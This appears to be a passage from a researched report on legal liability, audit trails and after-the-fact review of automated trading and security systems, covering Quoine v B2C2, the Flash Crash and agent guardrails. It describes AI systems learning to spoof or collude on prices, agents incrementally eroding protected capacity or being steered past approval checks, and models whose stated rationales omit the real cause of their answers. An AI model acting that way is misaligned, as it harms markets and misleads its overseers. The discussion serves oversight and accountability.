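The most detailed judicial discussion of what an algorithm's user "knew" comes from a contract dispute. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market maker. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, which stopped placing new orders. Over six days, the exchange almost ran out of orders to trade ether for bitcoin.

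The exchange's software then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as unable to repay it, and bought ether for them at the best available price. By then, the best offers came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the program had too few market prices to work from. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

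Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that its customers thought they were buying at roughly the market price, and that Boonen had programmed the fallback price to profit from such errors.

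The trial judge ruled for B2C2 in 2019, and in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that Quoine had broken its contract. They reasoned that a deterministic program, which always produces the same output from the same input, does only what its programmer told it to, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's. They asked whether Boonen, the programmer, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions.

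The majority considered what Boonen knew from the day he wrote the code until the contracts formed. If the person running an algorithm learns of a mistake before the contract forms and leaves the program on to exploit it, that knowledge counts too. Nobody showed that Boonen had known about Quoine's fault before the trades. The majority also thought that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, and that alone defeated part of Quoine's defence.

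Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances could only have concluded that the trades were a fundamental error. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them should not bind people to a bargain that anyone would immediately recognise as an error. He would have let the court set the trades aside unless B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoin to an innocent third party.

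The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, so a court should not invent one for them. Their approach gives traders more certainty. Mance's is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high, but reasonable traders might disagree about one that is 30% too high. However, the majority's approach has the same weakness as the law in Thakkar's case, because Boonen benefited from not thinking in any detail about how a trade at his fallback price could happen. Courts can reduce this advantage by asking what a programmer should have known, but under the Singapore rule the answer matters only if the programmer also behaved unconscionably.

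An exchange can avoid much of this argument if its contracts let it cancel obviously wrong trades. Quoine had posted such a rule on its website, but the courts held that the rule was not part of its agreement with B2C2. That agreement called completed orders "irreversible".

Proving that someone meant to exploit other people's programs may not settle a case. US prosecutors accused the Peraire-Bueno brothers of baiting cryptocurrency trading bots and seizing about $25 million. The bots made "sandwich attacks", which place trades just before and after another user's transaction to profit from it. According to Insurance Journal (2025), prosecutors said the brothers had studied the bots' strategies and planned the bait. The defence called this outsmarting rivals in a risky market. The trial ended in a mistrial in November 2025 (IBTimes UK, *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25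 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*). Nobody doubted that the brothers had meant to beat the bots, so the dispute was mainly about whether tricking them was dishonest.

### Three test cases

Coscia was a US criminal case and Quoine a Singapore contract case, so neither binds the other country's courts. But both courts looked for a person's intent or knowledge behind the program. How well this works depends on how much of the program's behaviour a person chose.

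Inferring intent from a program's design works best when the program follows a fixed rule. Suppose two firms run identical code that cancels a large order whenever a small order on the other side of the market trades. The first firm wrote in its specification that the orders are alternatives, so once one has traded, it no longer wants the other. The second firm wrote that the large order is there to move the price. Only the second firm is spoofing, and a court can distinguish them if it has the specifications or a witness like Jeremiah Park, the programmer who testified about the design of Michael Coscia's trading programs. If the second firm had written nothing down, prosecutors would need trading records as lopsided as Coscia's, in which small orders were filled far more often than large ones.

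Intent is harder to establish when a program's settings change daily. Suppose a programmer writes the same code with a timer that cancels large orders after ten seconds. Each day the operator picks the setting that made the most money in the previous day's tests, and by Friday the timer is down to 50 milliseconds. The large orders now almost never trade, but they move the price. If the operator understands this, the case resembles Coscia's, and each new setting is further evidence of intent. But perhaps the operator sees only that shorter times earn more. The programmer knows how the timer could mislead other traders, but not that anyone has changed it. The firm then has all the relevant knowledge, but neither person knows enough to intend the deception. If the firm treated the new setting as a material change, it would have to retest the program, and someone might then learn both that the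 timer had changed and how it could mislead traders.

The approach fails, at least at first, for a learning system that finds a manipulative tactic by itself. Suppose a firm trains a system by rewarding it for profit, and the system learns, without being told to, to place large orders and cancel them because this moves the price. This is plausible, since simulated trading algorithms have learned to collude without instructions. Manipulation traditionally requires a purpose, while AI systems optimise a reward, according to an article on Mondaq. Under the reasoning in Coscia, the early orders would probably not be spoofing, because no person intended to cancel them.

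This changes once somebody at the firm notices the pattern. If the head of the desk sees it on Tuesday and leaves the system running on Wednesday, then under the Quoine majority's reasoning, that knowledge would count from Tuesday onwards. The law would then apply sooner to a firm that watches its system closely than to one that doesn't watch at all.

The Quoine majority limited its approach to deterministic programs, but this limit is less useful than it seems. Many trained models fit the court's definition because they always give the same output for the same input once training stops. Yet no programmer chose their responses, so the court's reason for looking to the programmer doesn't apply to them. The trial judge expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses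 whose mental state should count when such a system makes a contract with no person involved at the time, a question the courts have not yet answered.

### Liability without intent

One option is strict liability, under which the user of a system pays for the harm it does, whatever anyone intended. Georgetown University (2024) sets out a version in which anyone who uses an AI model must ensure that it operates correctly and is liable "regardless of intent". Firms would then no longer benefit from not knowing what their systems might do. Strict liability seems fair for compensation, since the firm also keeps the profits, but much less fair as grounds for prison.

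Strict liability is also difficult to apply to spoofing. If a law dropped the word "intent", it would ban placing an order and cancelling it, which market makers do constantly. Lawmakers would have to define the offence by its pattern or effect, such as large orders that almost never trade but repeatedly move the price in favour of the firm's small orders. Firms could then break the law by accident, or deliberately spoof while staying just inside its limits.

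According to The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations*, the U.S. Senate bill *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023) would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent this. That defence makes the proposal closer to negligence than to strict liability. The article criticises the bill for assigning blame clumsily, and a provider may know much less than the trading firm about how the firm uses a model. Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill of the same name in the current Congress. According to PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act*, it would require, among other things, an official report on threats such as market manipulation and autonomous agents. The new bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

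A middle course is to hold people liable for recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. A desk head who had read that profit-trained systems can learn to spoof, and who deployed one without testing for it, might be reckless without wanting any spoofing. This standard would cover some learning systems that the reasoning in Coscia does not, but Congress would have to change the US spoofing offence, which requires a specific intent to cancel. It would also not cover someone who never considered the risk.

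A duty to supervise avoids the need to prove intent by making the failure to watch the system an offence in itself. RTS 6 requires trading firms to monitor their algorithms for disorderly trading. The SEC used similar reasoning against the trading firm Virtu, which it accused of failing to maintain policies to keep its own traders away from confidential data on customers' orders. According to Mondaq, the case ended with an injunction and a $2.5 million penalty. Because the claim was about the firm's controls, the SEC did not have to prove that a trader had misused the data.

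For the learning system, a duty to supervise seems the best of the three. It gives the firm a reason to look for manipulative patterns, and the firm can comply by testing and monitoring the system even if it cannot predict what the system will learn. But the penalty has to exceed what the firm could earn by not looking. A $2.5 million fine would not push a firm to look for a manipulative tactic that earns it $50 million.

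Legislators have been slow to write special liability rules for AI. The EU has scrapped its proposed AI Liability Directive, as Ashurst's *AI* (2026) notes. In England and Wales, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, published a statement in July 2026 on unintended harm caused by AI. The Taskforce concluded that existing contract and tort law will govern most cases, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes that the statement is guidance that does not bind the courts.

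This matters more for cyber-defence than the spoofing cases do. If security software wrongly disconnects a hospital's computers, the hospital will probably claim that the vendor broke the contract or was negligent (took less care than it reasonably should have), rather than that anyone intended the disconnection. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* notes that the taskforce's statement also considers whether someone could be negligent for not using AI. A company that made its security software wait for an analyst while an attack spread to its customers might therefore have to justify keeping a human in the loop.

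## Reconstructing and judging what happened

Michael Coscia's cancelled orders helped convict him because the exchange had kept a record of them. After-the-fact review of records is the only stage at which people can study a single automated decision for as long as they like. An investigator has to establish what happened and in what order, which program did it, and who is accountable for that program.

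### From a timestamp to a person

Suppose the price of a share collapses at 10:03 while three firms' algorithms are trading it. To find out which algorithm moved first, an investigator needs the firms' clocks to agree. In the EU, RTS 25, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574* (2017), limited how far those clocks could differ from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international time standard. A new regulation replaced RTS 25 in March 2026, and its limits are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025).

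| Trading activity | Largest permitted difference from UTC | Timestamp unit under RTS 25 | Timestamp unit since March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-frequency algorithms | 100 microseconds | 1 microsecond | 0.1 microseconds |
| Trading by voice, by negotiation, or by quotes that need a human response | 1 second | 1 second | 1 second |
| Any other trading | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond | Not listed |

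The new table has no row for "any other trading", so it doesn't specify a tolerance for an algorithm that is too slow to count as high-frequency.

The finer timestamps do not make the clocks more accurate. If one firm's clock is 100 microseconds fast and another's is 100 microseconds slow, both comply, but their records disagree by 200 microseconds. The winner of a typical race on the London exchange is only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead, so an investigator can't tell from the two firms' records who acted first. The exchange can, because a single computer received both messages, but no single computer receives both when the orders go to different exchanges. US tolerances are looser. FINRA lets most brokers' computer clocks differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds, long enough for an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second to send 50.

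Firms must also be able to identify the exact point in their systems where they apply timestamps, and keep that point the same. If one firm stamps an order when its algorithm decides to trade and another stamps it when the message leaves the building, the second firm will look slower than it was.

The next step is to find out who or what was behind the order. Under separate EU rules, the exchange's record of each order identifies the client, the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. Exchanges and high-frequency trading firms must keep these records for five years. Each trading firm gives its algorithms unique codes, which it cannot reuse for others. In a British bank, the investigator can look up the code in the algorithm inventory to find the owner, then check the bank's record of changes to see which version was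 running and who approved it.

The code identifies the algorithm but not the settings it used that morning, so a firm that overwrites its settings every day may be unable to reproduce the decision. If the firm has kept the settings, the program version and the market data the algorithm received, it can rerun the algorithm and check whether it makes the same choice.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

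The United States has tried to put all its share and option orders into one database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges to create it after regulators struggled to explain the 2010 Flash Crash (Schulp 2023, *The SEC Is Starting a Massive Database of Every Stock Trade*).

Before the CAT, investigators had to combine records from many sources. The main system for requesting data from brokers, which is still in use, covers only completed trades, so it is little help against spoofing. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the CAT collects an order's origin, each firm it passed through, and every change, cancellation and trade. If a fund sends a broker an order for 10,000 shares and the broker splits it between three exchanges, each firm reports its own part under its own identifier. The CAT's operator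 then links these reports into one history.

The exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was complete. Its designers had planned for 58 billion records a day, but 154 trillion events were reported in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year. The budget reached $248 million for 2025 and, after cuts, is $156 million for 2026.

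Brokers and exchanges have fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding arrangement but left the database intact, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). One reason was that the exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the system, as the National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model* (2025) explains. In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement that splits the cost equally among the exchanges, buyers' brokers and sellers' brokers. It forbids exchanges from charging their members a new fee to recover their share, and brokers' payments end in March 2028. The trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade association went back to court within days. Berry and Coleman (2026) supported them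 in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*. A separate class action disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

Critics have also called the CAT a threat to privacy. Schulp pointed out that thousands of people would have access to it and that hackers had broken into the SEC in 2016. The SEC later removed the most sensitive data. Since January 2026, the CAT has not had to hold customers' names, addresses or birth years. Investigators can still use a coded identifier to follow one customer's orders across brokers, but they have to ask a broker to identify the customer. This seems a reasonable compromise, since it slows investigators somewhat but leaves much less valuable data for hackers to steal.

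On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same information as now, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which will probably pass them on, so investors are likely to keep paying indirectly. The SEC (2026) will take comments for 60 days after formal publication. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027. The database does not seem in danger of closing. Corso (2026) reported in *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* that the exchanges told the SEC in June there was "no realistic fallback".

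The CAT still has a large gap because it covers shares and share options but not futures, which the CFTC oversees and where the Flash Crash began.

### Security logs and the board that read them

A company's security logs typically record who logged in and from where, which programs started, which computers exchanged data, and what alerts the detectors raised. If software isolates a laptop, the log should also give the time, the device, the alerts that led to the decision, and the name of anyone who reversed it. The EU's order records have a standard format, a clock tolerance in microseconds and a code for the algorithm responsible, but security logs have no general equivalent.

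CSET and the Alan Turing Institute recommended that autonomous defences archive each decision and its rationale so that auditors can check whether the action was lawful and proportionate. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the inference and decision to the action and its effects. If a defence system isolated a laptop from the network, this chain would connect the original alert to the hours of work the user lost.

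Logs are often incomplete because storing them costs money. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials by forging login credentials with a stolen Microsoft key. The State Department noticed the intrusion partly because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs than many customers had. Microsoft could not prove how the hackers had obtained the key, because it had not kept the relevant logs.

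These details became public largely through the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts that began work in 2022. The Board was loosely modelled on air accident investigators, but it had no power to demand evidence. In April 2024 it concluded that the 2023 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026) is partisan but correctly reports that the Board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into phone and broadband networks.

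In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of Congress from both parties wanted to create such a board after a series of technology outages. Their bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A new board would need the power to compel evidence, since companies whose conduct is in question have little reason to provide it voluntarily.

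### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, was a hard test of after-the-fact review. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC published their explanation, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September, 147 days later.

Markets were already falling that day because of fears about Greek government debt. The staff's account centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. All times are New York time.

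| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 14:32 | A fund company started an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 14:41 to 14:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, began to sell as well, and the price fell by about 3% |
| 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 | High-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, and the price fell by another 1.7% |
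| 14:45:28 | The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover |
| About 14:45 to 15:00 | Buyers withdrew from many individual shares, some of which traded for a penny and others for $100,000 |
| About 15:00 | Most shares were back near their earlier prices |
| That evening | Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades |

The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down by almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest.

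The staff focused largely on how the fund company's algorithm worked. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell about 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then raised the volume to 50,000 a minute by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 4,500, even though no new long-term buyers had appeared. The algorithm completed the whole order in about 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts using a mixture of algorithms and manual trading.

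On 21 April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors announced fraud, manipulation and spoofing charges against Navinder Sarao. Sarao, Jitesh Thakkar's customer, traded from his parents' house in London, and the official report on the crash had not mentioned him. Prosecutors alleged that he had used an earlier program to keep large sell orders a little above the market price as it moved. According to the CFTC, the program changed or replaced these orders more than 19,000 times on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

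### What researchers made of it

The day after the official report appeared, the CME, which runs the E-Mini market, disputed its emphasis on the fund company's order to sell 75,000 contracts. The CME said the order made up only 1.3% of that day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was running. But these percentages understate the algorithm's importance, because much of the volume consisted of traders passing the same contracts to each other. According to the official report, high-frequency traders bought a net total of about 3,300 contracts before they started to sell, and the fund company wanted to sell about 23 times that number.

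Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle, Mehrdad Samadi and Tugkan Tuzun examined the futures exchange's record of individual trades in *The Flash Crash* (2017). They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how much each account traded and how large a position it kept. These traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. They had never held large positions for long, so they had never been able to absorb such a large sale. This refines the official account, because the high-frequency traders may have made the fall worse simply by trading as they always did. A reviewer looking for misconduct or a malfunction that day would have found nothing unusual in their trading.

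When the E-Mini becomes cheaper than a fund that holds the same shares, some traders normally buy the E-Mini and sell the fund, which spreads selling pressure between the two markets. In another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019), Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that this activity broke down shortly before the worst of the crash, leaving the futures market to absorb the sales alone.

Sarao's part is the most disputed. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded that the state of the market and the large sale were enough to explain the crash, and that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused it. His program also stopped a few minutes before the price reached its low. Anyone who knew about the crash only from the 2015 headlines would probably have blamed the wrong person. Sarao's spoofing was still a crime,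 whether or not it moved the market.

### Where review falls short

The E-Mini's steepest fall took less than five minutes, but investigators needed five months to explain it and five years to charge Sarao. During such delays, other people can suffer the same harm. On the day of the crash, the CME contacted Sarao's broker about orders he had been placing before the market opened, yet prosecutors alleged that he continued spoofing for years afterwards.

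**Undoing trades.** The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40. If a share was worth $40 at that time, an investor who sold it at $15 got it back, but one who sold it at $17 did not, because $17 is only 57.5% below $40. Cancellation could also hurt people who had bought during the panic. If a trader bought the share at $15 and resold it at $38, the exchange cancelled the purchase but let the resale stand. The trader then owed a share and had to buy one at about $40, which turned a $23 profit into a $2 loss. Many market participants told the official investigators that uncertainty over which trades would survive made them less willing to trade. Such a rule can therefore deepen the next crash unless traders know the threshold in advance.

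The E-Mini records showed that buyers had disappeared, but investigators had to interview trading firms to find out why. Some firms' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving too fast, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. CSET's advice to log the rationale may not solve this problem for AI agents. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A written rationale is useful evidence of what the system produced at the time, but a reviewer should test it by changing the inputs and running the system again.

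**Shared causes.** Suppose a large sale alone would have lowered the price by 1%, and a shortage of buyers alone would also have lowered it by 1%, but together they lower it by 5%. Removing just one of them would have made the fall four percentage points smaller, so the two causes seem to account for eight points of a five-point fall. An investigator could split the blame equally, but this would be a convention that no record could confirm. The dispute over the Flash Crash is partly of this kind. The fund company, the high-frequency traders and the traders who stopped linking the two markets may each have been necessary for the crash, although no firm would have found a fault by reviewing its own system.

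A firm may have too few serious failures to tell quickly whether a new control works. If it has one about every ten years and the control halves that rate, the chance of five years without a failure rises only from 61% to 78%, so five quiet years are weak evidence that the control works. Reviewers with only one disaster to study also tend to prepare for that disaster, and the next one may start somewhere else.

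In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of unfamiliar historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the ending they were given as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they hadn't known it. Hindsight also makes the 97 emails that Knight Capital's staff ignored look like an obvious warning. To judge the staff fairly, a reviewer would need to know how many similar emails had arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong.

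Statistical warnings also need to be checked for hindsight. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that a measure of one-sided trading had reached unusual levels before the Flash Crash and could have warned of it. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko (2014) recalculated the measure and found that it peaked after the crash. One practical way to guard against hindsight is to give reviewers the records from the morning of an accident mixed with those from twenty ordinary mornings, without telling them which is which. If they can't identify the morning of the accident, it is unfair to blame a supervisor for missing the warning signs.

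Attackers can alter or disable the logs that investigators need. Microsoft reported in January 2021 that the hackers who compromised SolarWinds' software had turned off Windows logging on some victims' computers before working on them by hand, then turned it back on afterwards. Trading has some protection against this because the exchange has its own copy of every order a firm sends it. A company under cyber-attack often has only the records on machines that the attacker may control.

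It can protect them by immediately copying each record to a separate system, and by chaining the records together. The software calculates a short fingerprint of each record, and includes the previous fingerprint in the calculation:

fingerprint of record n = H(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

Here H is a hash function, which gives a completely different result if its input changes even slightly. If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker with full control of the computer could recalculate the whole chain, so the company must regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach. The chain also can't reveal events that the computer never recorded. To catch those, the company can have each machine send a short message every minute and investigate when the messages stop.

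### What review is good for

Despite these limits, review led to most of the changes after the Flash Crash, and some were made before there was a full explanation. The SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares five weeks after the crash, almost four months before the official report. In September 2010 it approved clearer thresholds for cancelling trades. In November it adopted the Market Access Rule and banned the placeholder quotes, such as offers to buy at a penny, that had produced the most absurd prices. None of these measures required settling the disagreement about the fund company's algorithm. Firms can also make changes before an investigation is finished. Citigroup cut its limit on order size three days after its mistaken basket, two years before regulators published their findings.

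Records also make compensation possible. When Facebook's shares first traded in May 2012, a software fault at the Nasdaq exchange left many investors unsure for hours whether their orders had gone through. Nasdaq later set aside up to $62 million for its member firms' losses. It could assess their claims because it had records of when each order arrived and what should have happened to it.

Penalties deter misconduct only if people expect to be caught. If spoofing earns $1 million and one spoofer in ten is caught, the penalty has to exceed $10 million to make spoofing unprofitable on average. If better records raise the chance of being caught to one in two, a penalty just over $2 million is enough. This may be the best financial argument for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), although nobody can count the offences it has prevented. Deterrence works less well on mistakes, since nobody plans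 to make one, but the prospect of a penalty can persuade managers to pay for testing.

The findings are most useful when they go to the people who decide on the next approval, rather than only into a compliance folder. A firm that replays the orders of 6 May 2010 in its test system can see whether a new algorithm would sell faster as volume rises, and can refuse to approve one that has no price limit. A security team can replay the alerts from its last mistaken isolation in the same way.

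### Learning without a disaster

A firm can review its algorithm's decisions before an accident happens. Suppose an algorithm sends a million orders a day and one in 1,000 breaks the firm's policy in a way that its controls don't detect. If staff check 3,000 orders at random, the chance of finding at least one bad order is 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). At a minute each, this takes 50 hours, which is feasible once a month. The same sample has only a 0.3% chance of including an order with a fault that affects one in a million. The firm should therefore add a second sample of the riskiest cases, such as the largest orders, those just below a limit, and those sent soon after a change.

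The random sample is still necessary, because the targeted one finds only the kinds of problem people have already thought of. In cyber-defence, it should include alerts on which the software took no action, because a missed attack, unlike a wrongly isolated laptop, doesn't prompt a user to complain.

Near misses provide even more material. If a firm's controls stop 99 of every 100 dangerous orders, the firm has 99 blocked mistakes to learn from for each one that reaches the market, and the blocked orders cost it almost nothing. Both Knight and Citigroup had smaller incidents before their large ones. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, argues more generally that organisations with little experience of disaster can learn from near misses.

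Aviation has the best-known system. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports of errors and close calls to NASA, which does not regulate them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that did not involve an accident or a crime. This gives pilots a reason to admit mistakes that nobody else noticed.

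Trading and cyber-defence have only parts of aviation's system for reporting near misses. Trading firms share statistics on how often their pre-trade controls trigger only if a supervisor asks. The EU's NIS2 directive allows organisations to report near misses voluntarily, and defines them as events that could have compromised a system but were prevented or did not happen. However, it does not give these organisations the general protection from penalties that aviation's system offers. A company that reports its own mistake to the authority that can fine it risks a fine so that its competitors can learn from the mistake. Companies would find it easier to report if an independent body removed names and published the lessons.

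Near misses can also mislead. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss often made riskier choices afterwards, because they took the good outcome as evidence that the danger was small. A blocked £400 million order can look like proof that the controls work. The reviewer should ask what would have happened if the same mistake had produced an order just below the limit, and whether anything else would have stopped it.

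## Where approval in advance fails

Approving a policy can substitute for approving each action only if the approvers can predict reasonably well what the system will do under it. Their prediction can fail because the situation is new, because individually harmless steps combine to cause harm, or because other systems react. It can also fail because the system itself has changed, or because an AI agent interprets its permission more broadly than the approvers intended.

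### A price below zero

On 20 April 2020 a US crude oil future settled at minus $37.63 a barrel. The pandemic had cut demand for oil and storage was filling up, so traders who could not take delivery had to pay others to take over their contracts. The broker Interactive Brokers had not prepared its system for negative prices, and some customers could not trade while their losses grew. In 2021 the CFTC ordered the firm to pay a $1.75 million penalty and more than $82 million in restitution.

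Before that month, a committee might have approved, without much discussion, software that treated a negative oil price as an error. A longer review might not have helped, because someone would have had to imagine a negative price before anyone could test for it.

The best reply is to approve conditions as well as actions. The permission then covers only the range of prices, volumes and volatility in which the firm has tested the system, and outside that range the system must request approval. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli proposes a strict version for military systems, in which the system would wait a limited time before a high-stakes action and abort if nobody authorised it.

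Doing nothing is a sensible default for a weapon, but Interactive Brokers' customers lost money because they could not trade. Automatic pauses at some trading firms also took buyers out of the market during the Flash Crash. So a firm has to choose a default for each kind of action. An algorithm operating outside its tested range might lose permission to open new positions but still be able to cancel orders and reduce existing positions. This works if software can measure the unusual condition, such as a negative price, but less well if every number is in its usual range and only the combination is new.

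### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Oktenli also argues that checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from the sequence. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives a civilian example of software that allocates capacity on a 5G phone network. The software can keep taking a little capacity from the emergency services, passing the check each time, until they can't recover their service in the required time. If each step may take 2% of what the emergency services have left, they lose half their capacity in about 35 steps (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49).

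A limit on the total solves this, just as a check on the running total of child orders stops a trading algorithm that keeps selling. But some harms come from combining different actions. For example, a company may let an agent read customer records and send email, but not want it to email those records to outsiders.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes software that handles such cases. It logs the types of action an agent has taken in a session and keeps the log where the agent cannot alter it. Before each new action, it checks the log against a list of forbidden combinations. For example, once the agent has read a customer record, the software blocks outside email for the rest of the session.

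There is a simple proof that the method works. Suppose every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one forbidden pair of actions. The agent would have to complete that pair to cause the outcome, but the software blocks whichever action comes second. The proof depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs that nobody changes during the session, and on the software checking actions one at a time even when several agents are working at once.

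Completeness is the hardest of these to achieve. An agent with 40 types of action has 780 possible pairs of actions, which a team could review in about a week, but 9,880 possible groups of three. The record also covers only one session, so it would miss an agent that saves a customer's details in its notes today and emails them tomorrow.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a method that instead tracks where information came from. Each new file includes a record of every source used to make it, so a summary of a confidential report is still recognisable as confidential when the agent pastes it into an email. This is more precise than blocking all outside email, although after a long task most files may draw on a confidential source.

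*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that some rule violations are visible only when somebody compares two runs of the system. For example, a bank may forbid its trading algorithm from using clients' confidential orders. A purchase of 500 shares looks the same whether or not the algorithm used those orders. To find out, the bank would have to rerun the algorithm without them and see whether it still buys the shares.

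Asking a person to approve the last step is not enough either. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a violation may already have happened by then, and that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval request through steps that each look harmless.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Two trading systems can each pass every test and still do harm together. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) showed this with simulated traders that learned by trial and error.

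In each round of the simulation, two traders know what an asset is worth. If it is worth more than usual, they buy, which pushes up the price and reduces the profit on each unit. Competing traders therefore buy more than would maximise their joint profit, whereas a cartel would buy less. Other investors trade at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price using the total orders and past data.

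The two traders used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of 46,500 estimates, one for every combination of 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes. A situation consisted of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After each round, the program updated one estimate:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

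At first the programs mostly chose order sizes at random, to learn what each size earned. Later they nearly always chose the size they estimated would earn the most. They could not communicate, and each pursued only its own profit.

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. A session ended when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. In a market with little random trading and many investors who responded only to the price, the traders earned about 10% more than competing traders would have. That extra profit was roughly three-quarters of what a perfect cartel would have gained.

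The programs had learned to trade cautiously and to punish aggressive trading. After a moderate price move, both traded cautiously in the next round. After a large move, which could mean that the other program had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, reducing their profits, and then became cautious again. The researchers confirmed this by disturbing the price with unexpected orders. Orders 0.25% as large as a program's usual order had no effect on average, but those of 2.5% or more triggered the punishment. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

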